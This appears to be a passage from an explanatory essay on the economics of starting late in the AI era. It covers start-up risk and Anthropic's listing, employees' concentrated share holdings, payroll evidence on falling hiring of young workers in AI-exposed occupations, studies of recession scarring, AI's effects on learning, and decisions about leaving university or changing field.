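A worker who gave up $100,000 a year in salary for four years would at least break even on average with a 1 percent chance of $44 million. But most people would value that chance at far less than its average payout of $440,000. Hall and Woodward calculated that a fairly cautious founder should value the whole venture at only slightly above zero, after allowing for the salary given up.

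An example with a standard formula for caution shows why. Suppose that:

satisfaction = −1 ÷ wealth

Someone who keeps an ordinary job will have $500,000 after a few years. If they start a company instead, lower pay will leave them with $350,000, plus a one-in-four chance of $23.2 million, which is worth $5.8 million on average. By this formula, the gamble is only as good as a certain $464,000, which is less than the job provides, so they should keep the job. A millionaire with the same chances should start the company, because ending up $150,000 behind would hardly affect them. This is one reason people who already have money can take the risk of entering AI early.

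Stories about Anthropic also leave out people who made a similar choice and were less lucky. In 2022 an AI researcher could have joined Inflection or Adept, well-funded new labs with famous founders. Two years later, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon had hired Adept's founders and part of its team. These people did not become poor, but nobody cites them as proof that an early start pays. A fair test would count the results for everyone who joined an AI start-up in 2021 or 2022.

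Anthropic's early employees were also unusual. The people a small group of former OpenAI researchers wanted to hire in 2021 could probably have earned a great deal at Google, whose shares have also risen. Their reward for choosing Anthropic is only the difference between what they made there and what they would have made at Google. Some of them had not joined for the money, and Fore reports that Anthropic has tried to favour applicants who care more about the work.

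Listed companies are safer than start-ups, but choosing one that will do well is still hard. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found in 2018 that more than half of American stocks since 1926 had earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. The best-performing 4 percent of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain over that debt.

### When salary and savings depend on one company

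Employees take more risk than outside investors because they can lose their job and their savings at the same time. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its staff held more than half of their workplace pension savings in Enron shares.

Anthropic's employees could not spread most of their risk straight away. According to Fore, they could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the company published its results for 2026. By 23 November the share price had fallen to about $88, 9 percent below the first day's close and 24 percent below its high.

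Big swings can shrink savings even when the average return is good. A share that rises by 80 percent one year and falls by 50 percent the next has an average yearly return of 15 percent, but it leaves its owner with 10 percent less than they started with. A gambler who stakes far more than the Kelly rule recommends loses money in the same way.

AI shares are better insurance for people who don't work in AI. If AI takes over a translator's job, the leading AI companies will probably be doing well, so gains on their shares could make up for some of the lost pay. An engineer at an AI lab gets this protection only if AI replaces its engineers while the lab prospers. If the lab fails, the engineer loses both the job and the value of the lab's shares.

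People outside the labs could get some of this insurance even before the listing, because a pension fund that held Amazon and Google shares had an indirect stake in Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent.

### Whether beginners can still get hired

For most young people, a late start means looking for a first job when AI can already do much of what beginners used to do. The most detailed American evidence comes from the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers at companies that used the payroll firm ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

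Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

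Some of the 19 percent gap could come from young people moving from exposed jobs to other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of them are out of work. If each group had 100 young workers and ten moved from exposed jobs to the others, all 200 would still have work. But the groups would now have 90 and 110 members, and the same calculation would show a gap of 18 percent. Such moves can't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

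Companies mostly adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had, and they did not cut base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job, and their employment grew in occupations that depend on this kind of knowledge.

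Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. It is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. The most common rival explanation is the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which made companies everywhere more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the rise in rates doesn't explain well why beginners suffered so much more than others. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

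South Korea has a similar pattern. The Bank of Korea reported in 2025 that the number of jobs held by people under 30 had fallen by 211,000 in three years, and that 208,000 of those losses were in the industries most exposed to AI. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, mostly in the same industries. The country has fewer young people every year, which would reduce their employment even without AI, but would not by itself concentrate nearly all the losses in exposed industries.

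Other researchers have found very little effect on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent. In the United States, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found in 2025 that workers in exposed jobs were doing no worse than others. These results mainly describe people who already had jobs, and the American payroll data also show little harm to experienced workers, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Both studies also predate the much more capable models of 2026.

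In a 2026 survey, about 3 percent of American workers said they had lost a job to AI. That would be roughly 5 million people, but American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million in an ordinary year. Workers may be wrong about why they lost a job, and the survey can't count jobs that companies would have offered to graduates but never advertised. Payroll data suggest that most of the damage is in those unadvertised jobs.

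There is therefore fairly good evidence that it has become harder to start in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. There is hardly any sign so far that established workers are losing their jobs.

### Whether a bad start lasts

Economists have learned a good deal about starting work at a bad time by comparing people who graduated in recessions with people who graduated in better years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian men who left college between the 1970s and the 1990s. Those who graduated in a typical recession at first earned about 9 percent less than those who didn't. The gap halved within about five years and was gone after about ten.

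If the pay gap from a bad start shrinks steadily from 9 percent to nothing over ten years, the total loss is about half a year's pay. If the gap stayed at 9 percent for a 40-year career, the loss would be 3.6 years' pay. The total loss therefore depends far more on whether the gap fades than on how large it is in the first year.

The loss lasted longer for some graduates than for others. Lisa Kahn studied white American men who graduated around the deep recession of the early 1980s and found that some of the loss remained after 15 years. In the Canadian study, graduates of less selective colleges and less well-paid subjects recovered more slowly. Most of those who recovered did so by moving to better employers when hiring picked up.

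Recessions may be a poor guide to AI's effect on young workers, mainly because companies want beginners again when a recession ends, but a company that has given its beginners' work to an AI may never want them back. Young people would then have no way to get the experience that protects older workers. On the other hand, a recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, while AI has so far affected some occupations much more than others, so a graduate has more places to look for work.

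Studies of declining occupations are a closer match. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues compared Swedish workers whose occupations later shrank with similar workers whose occupations did not. Over 28 years, the first group earned on average only 2 to 5 percent less in total than the second, though the lowest-paid workers in the first group lost up to 11 percent.

When American telephone companies automated their operators' jobs, many of the operators moved to worse-paid work. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the young women who came after them were about as likely to find work as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring more of them. In this case, women who started later did better than those who had already learned the old job.

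All these recoveries took time. A graduate who needs ten years to catch up will be fine if people can earn a living from work for another 40, but would never catch up if full automation came in three. The studies are good evidence against the idea that a bad first job ruins a career, but they don't show whether young people today will have enough working years to recover from one.

### How AI helps people who start late

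AI may also shorten the time latecomers need to catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by around twice as much among the newest and least skilled. After two months in the job, workers with the assistant did as well as those without it who had been there more than six months. The workers also seem to have learned from the assistant, since they kept some of the improvement when it stopped working.

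AI can help a latecomer learn a trade faster or let them avoid learning it, depending on how they use it. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, those who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on mathematics practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that both groups took without one. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and mostly avoided this harm.

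Skill with AI tools doesn't stay valuable for long. Many early users spent 2023 learning tricks for wording their requests, but later models followed plain instructions well enough that most of the tricks became unnecessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people each spend 200 hours a year learning AI tools, one starting three years before the other, and half of what they know becomes useless each year. Once the second person starts, the first person's lead in useful knowledge halves every year.

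| Years since the later person started | Useful hours, early starter | Useful hours, late starter | Early starter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 200 | 88% |
| 2 | 388 | 300 | 29% |
| 3 | 394 | 350 | 13% |
| 4 | 397 | 375 | 6% |

The early starter has put in 600 more hours but soon has almost no advantage from them. This weakens the hope, described by Piper, that familiarity with the tools will keep early adopters out of the underclass. An early adopter can still gain lasting benefits if the head start leads to a better job, useful contacts or a good reputation while few others have the skill. Knowledge of a trade also stays useful longer than knowledge of a tool. A tax adviser who understands her clients' businesses can learn this year's AI system in a few weeks, but someone who knows only the system would need longer to understand those businesses.

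AI that makes a skill easier to learn narrows the gap between early and late starters partly by making the early start worth less. It can also limit what latecomers gain, because employers have little reason to pay much for a job that anyone can learn in two months. Satellite navigation, for example, let people drive taxis in cities they barely knew, which helped Uber recruit huge numbers of new drivers. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found that after Uber arrived in an American city, the earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10 percent relative to those in other cities.

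### Leaving university or changing field now

The case for leaving university early depends mostly on what the student would do instead of studying. In 2024, full-time American workers with a bachelor's degree typically earned $1,543 a week, while those with some college but no degree earned $1,020. A student who leaves two years early and earns the lower wage will be about $106,000 ahead when their classmates graduate. The classmates then earn about $27,000 a year more, so they catch up a little less than four years later, or about six years after the student left.

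That estimate is rough. Counting tuition fees would make the catch-up date later, and so would allowing for the other differences between people who finish degrees and people who don't. If the degree itself causes only half of the pay gap, graduates need almost ten years to catch up. On these figures, someone sure that work would stop paying within three years would therefore be right to leave. But $106,000 before tax and rent would not lift anyone far up the wealth ranking, so even that person would gain little from leaving for an ordinary job.

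An offer of a well-paid research job at a leading lab is a different matter, and so is an offer of shares in a company that is growing fast. The Berkeley doctoral students who, according to Sun, decided to finish early had that kind of choice. They also already had a first degree to fall back on. Many universities let students take a year or two off and come back, which makes it much cheaper to find out whether an opportunity is real. Leaving to look for such an offer is a much worse bet, since beginners in programming and other exposed work are the people whom companies have become slowest to hire. (For people who want to influence how AI turns out, the value of studying first depends on other things as well as pay.)

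The payroll data give experienced workers little reason to rush to leave a field exposed to AI. A 40-year-old accountant who retrained as a nurse would give up years of the practical knowledge that seems to protect people now, and would start again as a beginner. She would probably do better to learn to use AI in accounting and keep some savings in case the losses spread from beginners to experienced workers. A student who has not yet chosen a field has less to lose by avoiding work that consists mainly of applying written rules. The recession studies suggest that, in a weak job market, it is better to take an imperfect first job and move on as soon as a better employer is hiring.

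Choosing a subject by this year's job market has often gone wrong, because a degree takes years and thousands of other students react to the same news. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science students at the American research universities in a yearly survey halved between 2000 and 2007. Those who enrolled near the low point graduated into the smartphone and social media boom. Hiring may not recover that way if AI keeps getting better at programming, but a student who switches to a subject that leads to other office work could find by graduation that AI has become good at that work too.
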